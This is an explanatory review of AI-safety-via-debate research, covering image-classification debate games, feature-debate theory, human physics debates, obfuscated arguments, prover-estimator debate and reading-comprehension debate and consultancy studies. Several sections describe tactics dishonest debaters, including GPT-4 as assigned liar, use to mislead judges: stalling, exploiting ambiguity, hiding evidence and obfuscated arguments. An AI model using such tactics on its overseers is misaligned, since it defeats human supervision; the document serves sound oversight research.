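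The four-turn debates trail the two-turn ones by roughly four to seven points in most rows, and the experimenters found no clear explanation. The limited search may be partly responsible, since the gap does not appear in the fixed-judge games, where the agents searched exhaustively.

### Who revealed which cell

If debate helps because the judge takes into account that opponents chose the evidence, the judge should do worse without information about which side chose which evidence. The experimenters tested this with shuffled controls, which are judges trained on cells selected in the same way but shown in random order to hide which ones came from the proposer.

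When the judge saw only cells, the shuffling lowered its accuracy in asymmetric debates on MNIST from 92.3% to 87.0% with two turns and from 85.2% to 73.7% with four. Part of the drop could have a mundane explanation. A judge that doesn't know which class the proposer named can guess it from the proposer's cells, and the guess is useful because the proposer is usually right.

When the judge was also given the claims, the advantage disappeared, and the asymmetric two-turn judge scored 93.3%, compared with 94.1% for its control. These judges used a narrower network, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable. Still, judge accuracy and selection accuracy were almost identical in every format, which means the judge had learned to adopt the proposer's answer nearly every time.

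The judge still has to lower its score when the cells contradict the claim. If it accepted every claim, all claims would score the same and the proposer would have no reason to pick the true one. Training on true labels pushes the judge to do this, but it is a small network that sees only four cells, which limits how well it can. Some false claims therefore still score higher than the truth, and the proposer will make them.

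### When both sides name the same class

Under the symmetric rule, a judge that saw only cells scored about 58%, slightly below the fixed judge's 60.6% with random cells, although the proposer was right 93.8% of the time in two-turn debates. This happens because the critic can give the same answer as the proposer. If the proposer says 5 and the critic calculates that any other digit would lose, the critic's best choice is also to say 5. The payoff is then the score for 5 minus the score for 5, which is zero whatever the cells show, so neither side has any reason to reveal a useful cell.

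Showing the judge the claims brings its accuracy back to 94%, but probably because it can copy the answer, since the debaters still gain nothing from good evidence once they agree. The "last" rule restores that incentive. The critic must still name a class eventually, but it cannot cancel the payoff in advance, so the proposer has to show cells under which its own class wins. However, when the judge saw only cells, two-turn selection accuracy was lower under this rule, at 88.1% against 93.8% under the symmetric rule. The rule also gives the critic some of the freedom that the liar lost by having to precommit in the 2018 game.

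A simpler fix, used in most debate experiments, is to forbid the debaters from giving the same answer. The experimenters reject this for real use because nobody has a reliable test of whether two free-form answers are really different.

They also trained judges to estimate whether the proposer's claim was correct, instead of which class the image belonged to. Selection accuracy dropped to about 10%, which is chance, for ten of the thirteen judges, even though their training loss fell steadily. Those ten judges probably learned to predict "false" every time without learning to recognise anything. If nine claims in ten are false, that prediction is right about 90% of the time.

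### How much the critic contributes

The experimenters conclude that against a fixed judge the critic acts mostly as a regulariser, keeping the proposer away from the rare masks that fool the judge. According to the complexity argument for debate, an opponent should do more than that by letting the judge settle a harder kind of question, here "are there two cells that support this class whatever two cells the critic adds?" If that were happening, debate should have clearly beaten both the average over all masks and the consultant with a trained judge, but it did not clearly beat either.

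The evidence supports this reading for these images, but "mostly" understates the value of restraint, since preventing judge hacking is a large part of what debate is for. Adding randomness to the consultant was the alternative restraint, and it worked because random cells happen to favour the true class on average. The experimenters point out that random lines from a book would seldom help anyone answer a question about it. A critic doesn't depend on random evidence favouring the truth, and nobody has to decide how much randomness to add.

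The results with trained judges are stronger evidence against the complexity mechanism than those with a fixed judge, which treats all evidence as random and so could never have used an opponent's choices. But the trained judges are very small networks that see a ninth of an image, and a judge may need some minimum ability to follow an exchange. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that, among language models, debate improved on consultancy specifically when the judge was above a capability threshold.

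### Training the judge without knowing the answers

An objection raised in 2018 was that training a judge on debates requires already knowing the correct answers. This applies fully to the repeat, where every update to a judge used the true label. The 94% accuracy on MNIST therefore does not show how accurate people would be when supervising agents on questions nobody can answer.

The experimenters accept that their procedure is unrealistic, but they defend training the judge as a way to test whether debate's advantage over consultancy depends on correctable biases. The theory of debate assumes a judge whose only limitation is computing power. If debate wins only when the judge has correctable biases, it wins for a different reason than the theory gives, and its advantage might not carry over to settings with different biases. Consultancy and debate judges learn from the same labels, so the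 labels alone cannot explain a difference between them.

Training a judge on true labels can, however, hide a critic's benefit, because it removes errors that the critic would have countered. Someone who supervises an AI system on questions without known answers can practise on other questions first, but cannot be corrected after every debate that matters. That supervisor is somewhere between a trained judge and a fixed one, and the gains of 4.8 to 22.9 points are more relevant the closer the supervisor is to the fixed judge.

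### When revealing evidence is enough

Kovařík and Carey use a theoretical model, feature debate, to explain when such games should work. They define a debate as truth-promoting if optimal debaters always give correct answers. If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on at most N, the debate is truth-promoting because either debater can reveal everything relevant without the other's cooperation. This is no longer guaranteed when the answer depends on N + 1 features.

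A row of covered coins shows how abruptly this happens. Each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, each debater may uncover two, and they debate whether the number of heads among certain coins is odd. When the question concerns two coins, an honest debater can answer it by uncovering both. But with three, the opponent can waste its moves on irrelevant coins. The judge then sees only two of the three, and its belief stays at 50% because the last coin could still change the answer. Debaters in the model score higher the closer their answers are to the judge's final belief, so both do best to answer "50%", even though the true answer is either yes or no.

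If heads are rare, a judge answering the same question is confident but unstable. After each reveal, it thinks there are probably no more heads, so each new head flips it from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other.

A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which one feature looks like a fatal problem unless a second feature fixes it. The dishonest debater reveals the problem in one move, and the honest debater must use a move to reveal the fix. In harder versions, the fix takes several moves, and the honest debater runs out of time.

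The outlook is better when a few features carry most of the weight. Kovařík and Carey consider a case in which each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, and each move reveals one binary digit of one feature. If L limits how far the answer can vary, the error is at most

L / 2<sup>⌊√N⌋</sup>,

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1 and nine moves each, the error cannot exceed one eighth, long before the judge has seen everything.

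The image games are probably closer to this kind of question than to the coins, since a few random cells already give a good deal of information about the class. The model may also explain why the image consultant did so well alone. A consultant rewarded only for agreeing with the judge's final belief could reveal irrelevant features and repeat what the judge thought at the start. The image consultant gets a higher reward when the judge is more confident, so it has to reveal something that shifts the judge's belief, and a trained judge's belief is hard to shift in the wrong direction.

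Neither the model nor the image games let debaters argue about what the evidence means. The experimenters tried to add this in a small way by letting the agents attach one bit to each cell. Any meaning the bits had was to emerge in training. Accuracy barely changed, and the proposer used its bits mainly to repeat the class it had already named. The experimenters suspect that arguments are most useful to a judge that has the evidence but lacks the computing power to work through it.

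Kovařík and Carey likewise expect much of debate's power to come from claims that go beyond single features. In their example, the judge may inspect one pixel of a picture. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is a dog's ear, and the other says it is a white cat's collar. Each claim commits the debater to further claims, until the two disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, which the judge can then inspect.

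## Early debates between people, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, alongside their MNIST experiment, Irving and colleagues tried a debate game with people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge, and one of them has to argue for the wrong animal. They talk to the judge in ordinary language and may draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. The debaters may lie, but each may also reveal one pixel of the photograph, which is always genuine.

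### What a single pixel can settle

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice, the honest debater, draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is defending a dog, can't admit that there is a green eye, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it. Alice draws a thin rectangle around the spot and replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom. If Bob says that it does, Alice can reveal a pixel there to prove him wrong. Otherwise, he has to explain why the blade is so short. Each time Bob lies, Alice, who can see the photograph, has another false claim to attack.

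Allowing each debater to reveal one pixel makes any false claim about colour risky, even if nobody reveals one. Alice can describe the colours of a dozen places in the photograph, and if any description is false, Bob can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, the judge can infer that she was telling the truth.

Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" once the players knew the game, and the honest debater usually won. However, they played informally and gave no number of games or win rate. They also usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, because they found that people need time to construct a detailed lie. This limit helped the liar, which makes the honest wins somewhat more impressive. But the need for it also suggests that honesty won partly because people are slow at inventing a consistent false picture, and a capable AI system might not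 be so slow.

### Physics questions for judges who don't know physics

A team at OpenAI ran a more sustained series of human debates in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) that they wanted rules that would let people who don't know a subject reliably get correct answers from people who do.

Most of their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. But a debater can easily construct a plausible argument that the level rises or falls.

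The debaters, who included contractors and members of the team, knew more physics than the judges. Barnes sometimes argued both sides herself. The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who read debates written as free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after reading debates with the no-help baseline and with their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong, an early method similar to consultancy.

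The team abandoned this plan because the workers rushed, and because the debates also failed with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and decided that a statistically detectable gain would not be enough. It spent its time looking for ways the debates failed, so the write-ups describe many failures but don't report judge accuracy or how often the honest debater won.

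By late 2020, the team was recruiting judges through another online service, Positly. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that the team accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected judges who could follow an argument but did not already know the subject.

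### How dishonest debaters escaped

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater often avoided the weak part of the argument by ignoring a question or pretending not to understand it. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had varying density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question, which gained time and changed the subject. Other dishonest debaters divided the problem in a misleading way, so that each claim was true but the claims together pointed to the wrong answer.

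Barnes and colleagues responded with a more rigid format. Each debater wrote a short argument of two to four claims and could object to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

This made ambiguity a bigger problem. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together or only the remaining ice. The displacement increases only if it means the remaining ice, but the water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest debater attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step true.

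The remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy does not know which step the honest debater will attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion that water spills over. If it says "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

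Unlike a language model, a person can't easily be copied, so human debaters had to go back and replay part of the debate when an answer surprised the opponent. This required some good faith from both. The team also proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped, but again gave no figures.

Another problem was deciding which dispute to pursue. A judge who doesn't know physics can only guess, and a dishonest debater can waste rounds on irrelevant points. Barnes and Christiano had debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times and win back the points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding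 a mistake.

The researchers also changed how they scored uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the exaggeration wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score removes the incentive to exaggerate. Compared with saying 98%, the dishonest debater gains log(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true and loses log(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. On average, exaggerating lowers the score by about 0.09.

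### Flaws that neither side can find

All these rules assume that the honest debater knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a dishonest debater can often make an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the error even though both know the argument is wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, the product of two enormous primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. In a slightly simplified version, the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor between 2 and its square root. He splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If she challenges the half with no factor, everything he says from then on is true and she loses. Otherwise, he splits the half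 she chose again. By guessing, she would choose correctly at all of the first 20 splits in only about one debate in a million, and even then the remaining range would be far too large to search.

The trick also works on questions that don't involve prime numbers. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater can pick a statement A that neither side can settle and claim both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), but anyone unsure about A cannot tell which. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way, producing four claims with one error among them, then eight, and so on.

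Barnes found a natural case while arguing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident the distances were equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted further. She was fairly sure this argument contained a mistake but could not find it.

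A judge who ignores vague complaints that a long argument contains an error somewhere will accept obfuscated false answers. But a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a correct argument, so a judge who accepts such complaints will reject many true answers. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for physics questions, the arguments had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims to favour the honest side. They concluded that debate could be trusted only when an argument was short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

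There is limited evidence that people can reliably produce such arguments. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written several obfuscated arguments and judged informally that the method would work with practice. In August 2020, the team had asked for outside help in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, and Barnes considered offering prizes for dishonest wins, but the December update reports no systematic test. The logical construction is sound, but it is uncertain how often such arguments are available on real questions and whether judges would find them convincing.

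### What the physics debates lacked

In the cat-versus-dog game, the honest debater can end a dispute in one move by revealing the right pixel, which they can see. The judge needs no expertise to tell that a pixel is green.

Neither condition held reliably in the physics debates. The judge had to understand displacement to assess even a narrow claim about it. The team also preferred questions that debaters could answer by understanding the problem instead of citing an observation. It had trouble with a question about slinkies, for example, because videos clearly showed how a slinky behaves but nobody on the team could find a good explanation. This preference was sensible for studying reasoning, but it excluded questions on which a video could have given the judge direct evidence, as a pixel does in the MNIST debates.

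A factor of RSA-2048 would be decisive evidence, because the judge could check it with one division. The honest debater knows that a factor exists but can't name one. Cross-examination produces contradictions between answers, which a judge can easily check, but it cannot help a debater find an error that neither side can locate.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way around the problem is to avoid narrowing the argument down at all. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation. But debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people can check, so debate loses much of its brevity.

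*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still narrows the debate each round but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim. Alice earns points if Bob's later estimates, or the human judge's verdict in the final round, show that she was right about which way he erred.

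Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low, and the judge checks it. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. It is also zero if she says the estimate is too high. On average, then, she gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

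Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can keep her from gaining much from false answers, and that he needs only moderately more computation than she does. How much more depends on the number of subclaims, q, because their bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so a real Bob would have to learn his strategy through training.

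An honest Alice is guaranteed to do well only if her argument is stable, meaning small errors about the subclaims cannot greatly affect the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so an error rate of 1/4 per favourable study can make the conclusion certainly wrong, and ρ is 4.

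A proof in which all ten steps must be correct is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the proof fails 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. In training, choosing subclaims at random over six rounds with ten subclaims each would expose a single flaw about once in a million debates. A useful training signal takes on the order of 4<sup>6</sup>, or about 4,000, debates when ρ is 4, but a million when ρ is 10, which is no better than choosing at random.

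When an argument is unstable, the protocol favours rejecting it even if it is true. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but it leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) gave a plainer account of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied in the comments that it should not substantially change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had described the difficulty of telling long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed and added that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

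The theory is still changing. Three additional authors found and fixed an error in how the main theorem of an earlier preprint defined stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol and describes prover-estimator debate as a solution only for problems that can be divided in a stable enough way.

### The first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium, trained language models to play the prover and the estimator on QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both players began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and stronger commercial models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every round of training to make its probabilities accurate, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth round.

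Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

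These results contradict several assumptions behind the theory. The estimator was not well calibrated, the prover did not find good responses to it, and the arguments did not break down into coherent parts, let alone stable ones. The rewards were also noisy because the judge models' verdicts were only weakly related to whether answers were correct.

Guan and Hou's experiment cannot establish their claim that the failure was structural and not merely a matter of scale. With at most 100 rounds of training, the smallest prover received only about 20 updates. It barely changed, so its results are weak evidence of where longer training would lead. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge models' labels for the subclaims, whereas in the original protocol it learns from winning and losing against the prover. The debates were shallow, and none of the tests contained deliberately hidden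 flaws. The study shows that small models could not yet play the game competently, so it could not test whether the game protects against obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are reliable, and adding hidden flaws only after joint training is stable.

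## Human debaters on reading-comprehension questions

The physics debates gave judges little evidence they could check themselves. Researchers at New York University (NYU) instead had people argue about short stories and support their claims with quotations. In two experiments in 2022, the arguments did not make judges more accurate. In a third experiment in 2023, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. That experiment changed almost every part of the design, including the baseline, so its result conflicts less with the earlier ones than it seems to.

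### A story in place of the picture

All three experiments used questions from *QuALITY*, a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), and most are old science fiction stories. Freelance writers read each passage in full and wrote questions with four possible answers, earning bonuses for questions that people could not answer by skimming. To find these, Pang and colleagues gave five people 45 seconds per question, including 40 seconds to search the passage. If most of them answered wrongly, the question went into the "hard" subset, which makes up half of the 6,737 questions. The majority vote of people with unlimited reading time was correct on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

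In these experiments, the story serves the same purpose as the hidden image in the MNIST game, since it contains evidence for one answer but is too long to show the judge in full. Because the plots are invented and obscure, judges rarely know the answer beforehand. The best language model that Pang and colleagues tested scored only 55.4%. Samuel Bowman, who worked on all three experiments, said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the team began with human debaters because language models were not yet reliable enough at the task.

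### One argument for each answer

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one. An argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three snippets copied from the passage. Writers earned $0.10 for each judge they persuaded of a correct answer and $0.50 for each persuaded of a wrong one, because wrong answers were harder to defend.

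The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole passage. They rotated through three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with both sides' snippets, and the passage with the snippets and arguments. No worker judged the same question twice.

Judges were more accurate with snippets, but adding arguments did not help further. For about half the questions, the wrong answer had misled both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were 68.0% accurate with the passage alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

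Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments failed because the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out flaws in the other's case. Mistrust may also have contributed. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some of them after being misled. The time limit seems a less likely cause, since pilot tests with limits between 60 and 120 seconds gave similar results. But judges who saw arguments took a median of 57 seconds, only three seconds longer than judges who saw just the snippets, so many probably didn't read the arguments closely.

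### Adding a reply

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) next added replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hiring ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully: they tried out 32 people from Upwork and kept the better-performing half. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and, as before, could see the full passage. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the replies. In a comparison condition, they saw the snippets without any arguments.

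Judges could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure of an answer, and the experimenters later raised this threshold to 75%. The table shows the judges' final answers.

| Abstaining pays below | What judges saw besides the passage | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | snippets, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
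| 75% | snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | snippets, arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Arguments made no statistically significant difference to judges' accuracy under either rule. The replies did not help either. Under the first rule, judges who saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the replies and 72.2% afterwards.

The arguments seem to have been written well enough. When the experimenters rated a sample, each type of argument averaged more than 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the replies addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. They suspected that the questions were part of the problem, because some asked about matters of interpretation, such as a story's mood, where the "wrong" answer was partly defensible. They concluded that for reading comprehension "debate is not a helpful format", though it might still help with highly technical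 tasks.

### Judges who could read only quotations

Michael and colleagues also used reading-comprehension questions but did not show the judge the passage. Their 19 participants, all NYU employees at the time, included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. Participants both debated and judged, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story. The experimenters took questions from the hard subset and left out any that readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context.

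A debate began with the judge stating how likely each of two answers seemed. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and afterwards took turns. Each could write 750 characters per round, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. The software highlighted these in yellow, so the judge knew they came word for word from the story. After every round, the judge updated the probabilities and either continued or ended the debate. The judge could also ask questions at this point.

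The judge's score was

log<sub>2</sub>(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a judge who is 90% confident, another round is worth the penalty if it will raise that confidence to 92%. A judge who answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1.

The experimenters compared debate with consultancy. In both formats, the debaters or consultants were either people or GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and the judges were always people.

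| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate was ten percentage points more accurate than consultancy and about two thirds as long. Judges saw less of the story in debate, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Some questions were ambiguous or had wrong official answers, so the experimenters estimated that even a fully informed judge would answer only about 92.5% correctly. Debate closed a little over half of the gap between consultancy's accuracy and that estimate. In the other three formats, judges would on average have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping.

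The evidence for the ten-point difference is fairly weak. Its p-value was 0.04, and with samples of this size, a 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The experimenters also began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not add consultancy until June, so judges had more practice with debate. The difference remained only just significant after an adjustment for differences in which judges took part in each format.

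### How the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues include one question in all four formats, chosen because it shows the contrast well. In the story, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans. He means to use them as scapegoats, but the tempting wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. One line in the story seems to support the wrong answer: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

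In the human debate, the dishonest debater quoted this line, and after one round the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance. The honest debater then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car to incriminate them. The judge ended the third round 99% confident in the right answer. In the human consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer and kept returning to the same line. The judge asked for evidence on the other side, for the start and end of the story, and for proof of Pashkov's motives. After 11 rounds, the judge still had not learned about the planted invoice and chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

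The experimenters sorted the mistaken verdicts, about two dozen in each human format, by cause. A verdict could have several causes, and the table shows the most common ones.

| Cause of the mistake | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | | 52% |
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear honest argument | 38% | 20% |
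| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debaters did not respond to each other | 21% | 0% |

According to the experimenters, more skilful debating would remove many of the mistakes in debate, while a more skilful consultant would hide evidence even better. This is plausible, but dishonest debaters would improve too, and the experiment cannot show whether honest or dishonest debaters would benefit more. The debaters were already skilled and practised for months, yet some errors persisted. Bowman said that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

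### Why GPT-4 showed no advantage for debate

When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It revealed less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much lower than people for engaging with its opponent's arguments. On the Pashkov question, both copies of GPT-4 kept quoting the same line until the judge called the debate circular and ended it. The judge was then 65% confident in the right answer.

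GPT-4 was also worse than humans at deceiving judges, succeeding in 13% of its dishonest consultancies compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges learned to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, which often gave away the correct answer. When a dishonest consultant reveals the answer, an opposing debater has little to add. Judges were less accurate (74%) when GPT-4 was honest, perhaps because they never caught it in a lie and so never knew whether to trust it.

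Michael and colleagues read the four results as a trend in which more skilful debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The averages fit this trend, but neither human format differed significantly from the GPT-4 formats. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill, since OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues tested the trend in 2024 with a range of language models.

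### What changed between 2022 and 2023

| Feature | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | all of it, for 90 seconds | all of it, for five minutes per judgment | quotations only, with no time limit |
| Quotations | one to three per argument | the same, plus optional ones in replies | up to 250 characters per debater per round |
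| Exchange | one argument each | one argument and one reply each | continues until the judge stops it |
| Judge's questions | no | no | yes |
| Debaters | freelance writers | freelance writers | mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | Mechanical Turk workers | selected freelancers | the same people who debated |
| Comparison | the same material without arguments | the same material without arguments | consultancy |

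The last row explains much of the apparent contradiction. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and some well-chosen quotations. The 2023 experiment tested whether an opponent helps a judge who depends on an unreliable expert. An opponent could help in the second situation even if arguments don't help in the first. The 2022 experiments had no consultants. In the 2023 experiment, no judges saw the quotations without the arguments, so it is unclear how much of the 84% came from the quotations alone.

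Hiding the story is probably the most important of the other changes. Michael and colleagues suspect that the earlier judges paid little attention to the arguments because they learned more from skimming the passage. Those judges still had room to improve, since people who read the whole passage do much better. Elasky and colleagues similarly attribute debate's success in hidden-passage experiments to the evidence it brings out. The amount of evidence can't explain debate's advantage over consultancy, because consultants quoted more than debaters did. The opponent probably helped by quoting what the other side wanted to leave out.

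The number of rounds seems less important. Adding one reply made no difference in 2022, and the human debates in 2023 averaged only 2.7 rounds. However, debaters who know that another round may follow have more reason to avoid claims an opponent could refute. Questions from the judges may also have helped, but Khan and colleagues later found that judges' questions had only a small effect when language models debated.

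Kenton and colleagues describe the later success as achieved with "strong human debaters". The debaters' skill may well have mattered, but the judges changed as much as the debaters did. In 2023, the judges knew the dishonest tactics from having used them, learned the correct answer after each session, and discussed their mistakes in regular meetings. The more accurate half of them were right in at least 90% of human debates. Separating the effects of the debaters and the judges would require giving the 2023 judges the full story for five minutes, or giving the 2022 arguments to judges who cannot read the story, and none of the three experiments did either.

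The 2023 result also comes from a single kind of question. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called the result evidence for using debate once models argue well enough, but noted this limit. The judges had no strong opinions about the stories, so the experiment did not test whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* examines that question.

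### Quotations compared with pixels

Debaters can choose which verified quotations to reveal but cannot forge them, as with pixels in the MNIST game. The line about disturbances near the United States is like a pixel on the lower curve of a 5 when the liar has claimed the digit is a 6. It is real and fits the false claim, but it stops being convincing once the judge sees other evidence.

However, quotations are easier to misuse than a pixel's brightness, because their meaning depends on the surrounding text. In one debate, a debater defending the correct answer quoted a passage where "the woman" raises a gun, and falsely claimed that this was someone other than the heroine. The quotation was genuine, but it didn't show whom the phrase referred to. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge chose the wrong answer. Because debaters could make false claims about what they quoted, the story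 debates are closer to the cat-versus-dog game, where players could say anything but had only one pixel each to prove it.

Neither pixels nor quotations can easily show that something is missing. In the MNIST game, the honest debater cannot reveal the black gaps that distinguish a 5 from an 8. Similarly, one of the 2022 writers claimed that a story never mentions bounty hunters, which no short quotation can prove. A human judge, unlike the MNIST judge, can get around this by asking the other side for proof. In a debate about who owned an asteroid, one debater claimed that a character's grandfather had bought it. The judge asked for a quotation that said so, the debater couldn't supply one, and the judge correctly chose the other answer.

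In the image game, debate lost its clear advantage over consultancy when experimenters trained the judges on the correct labels. The human judges also learned the correct answer after every session, but they still did better with debate. One possible reason is that the human consultants could not choose their side, which made consultancy a weaker baseline than in the image game.

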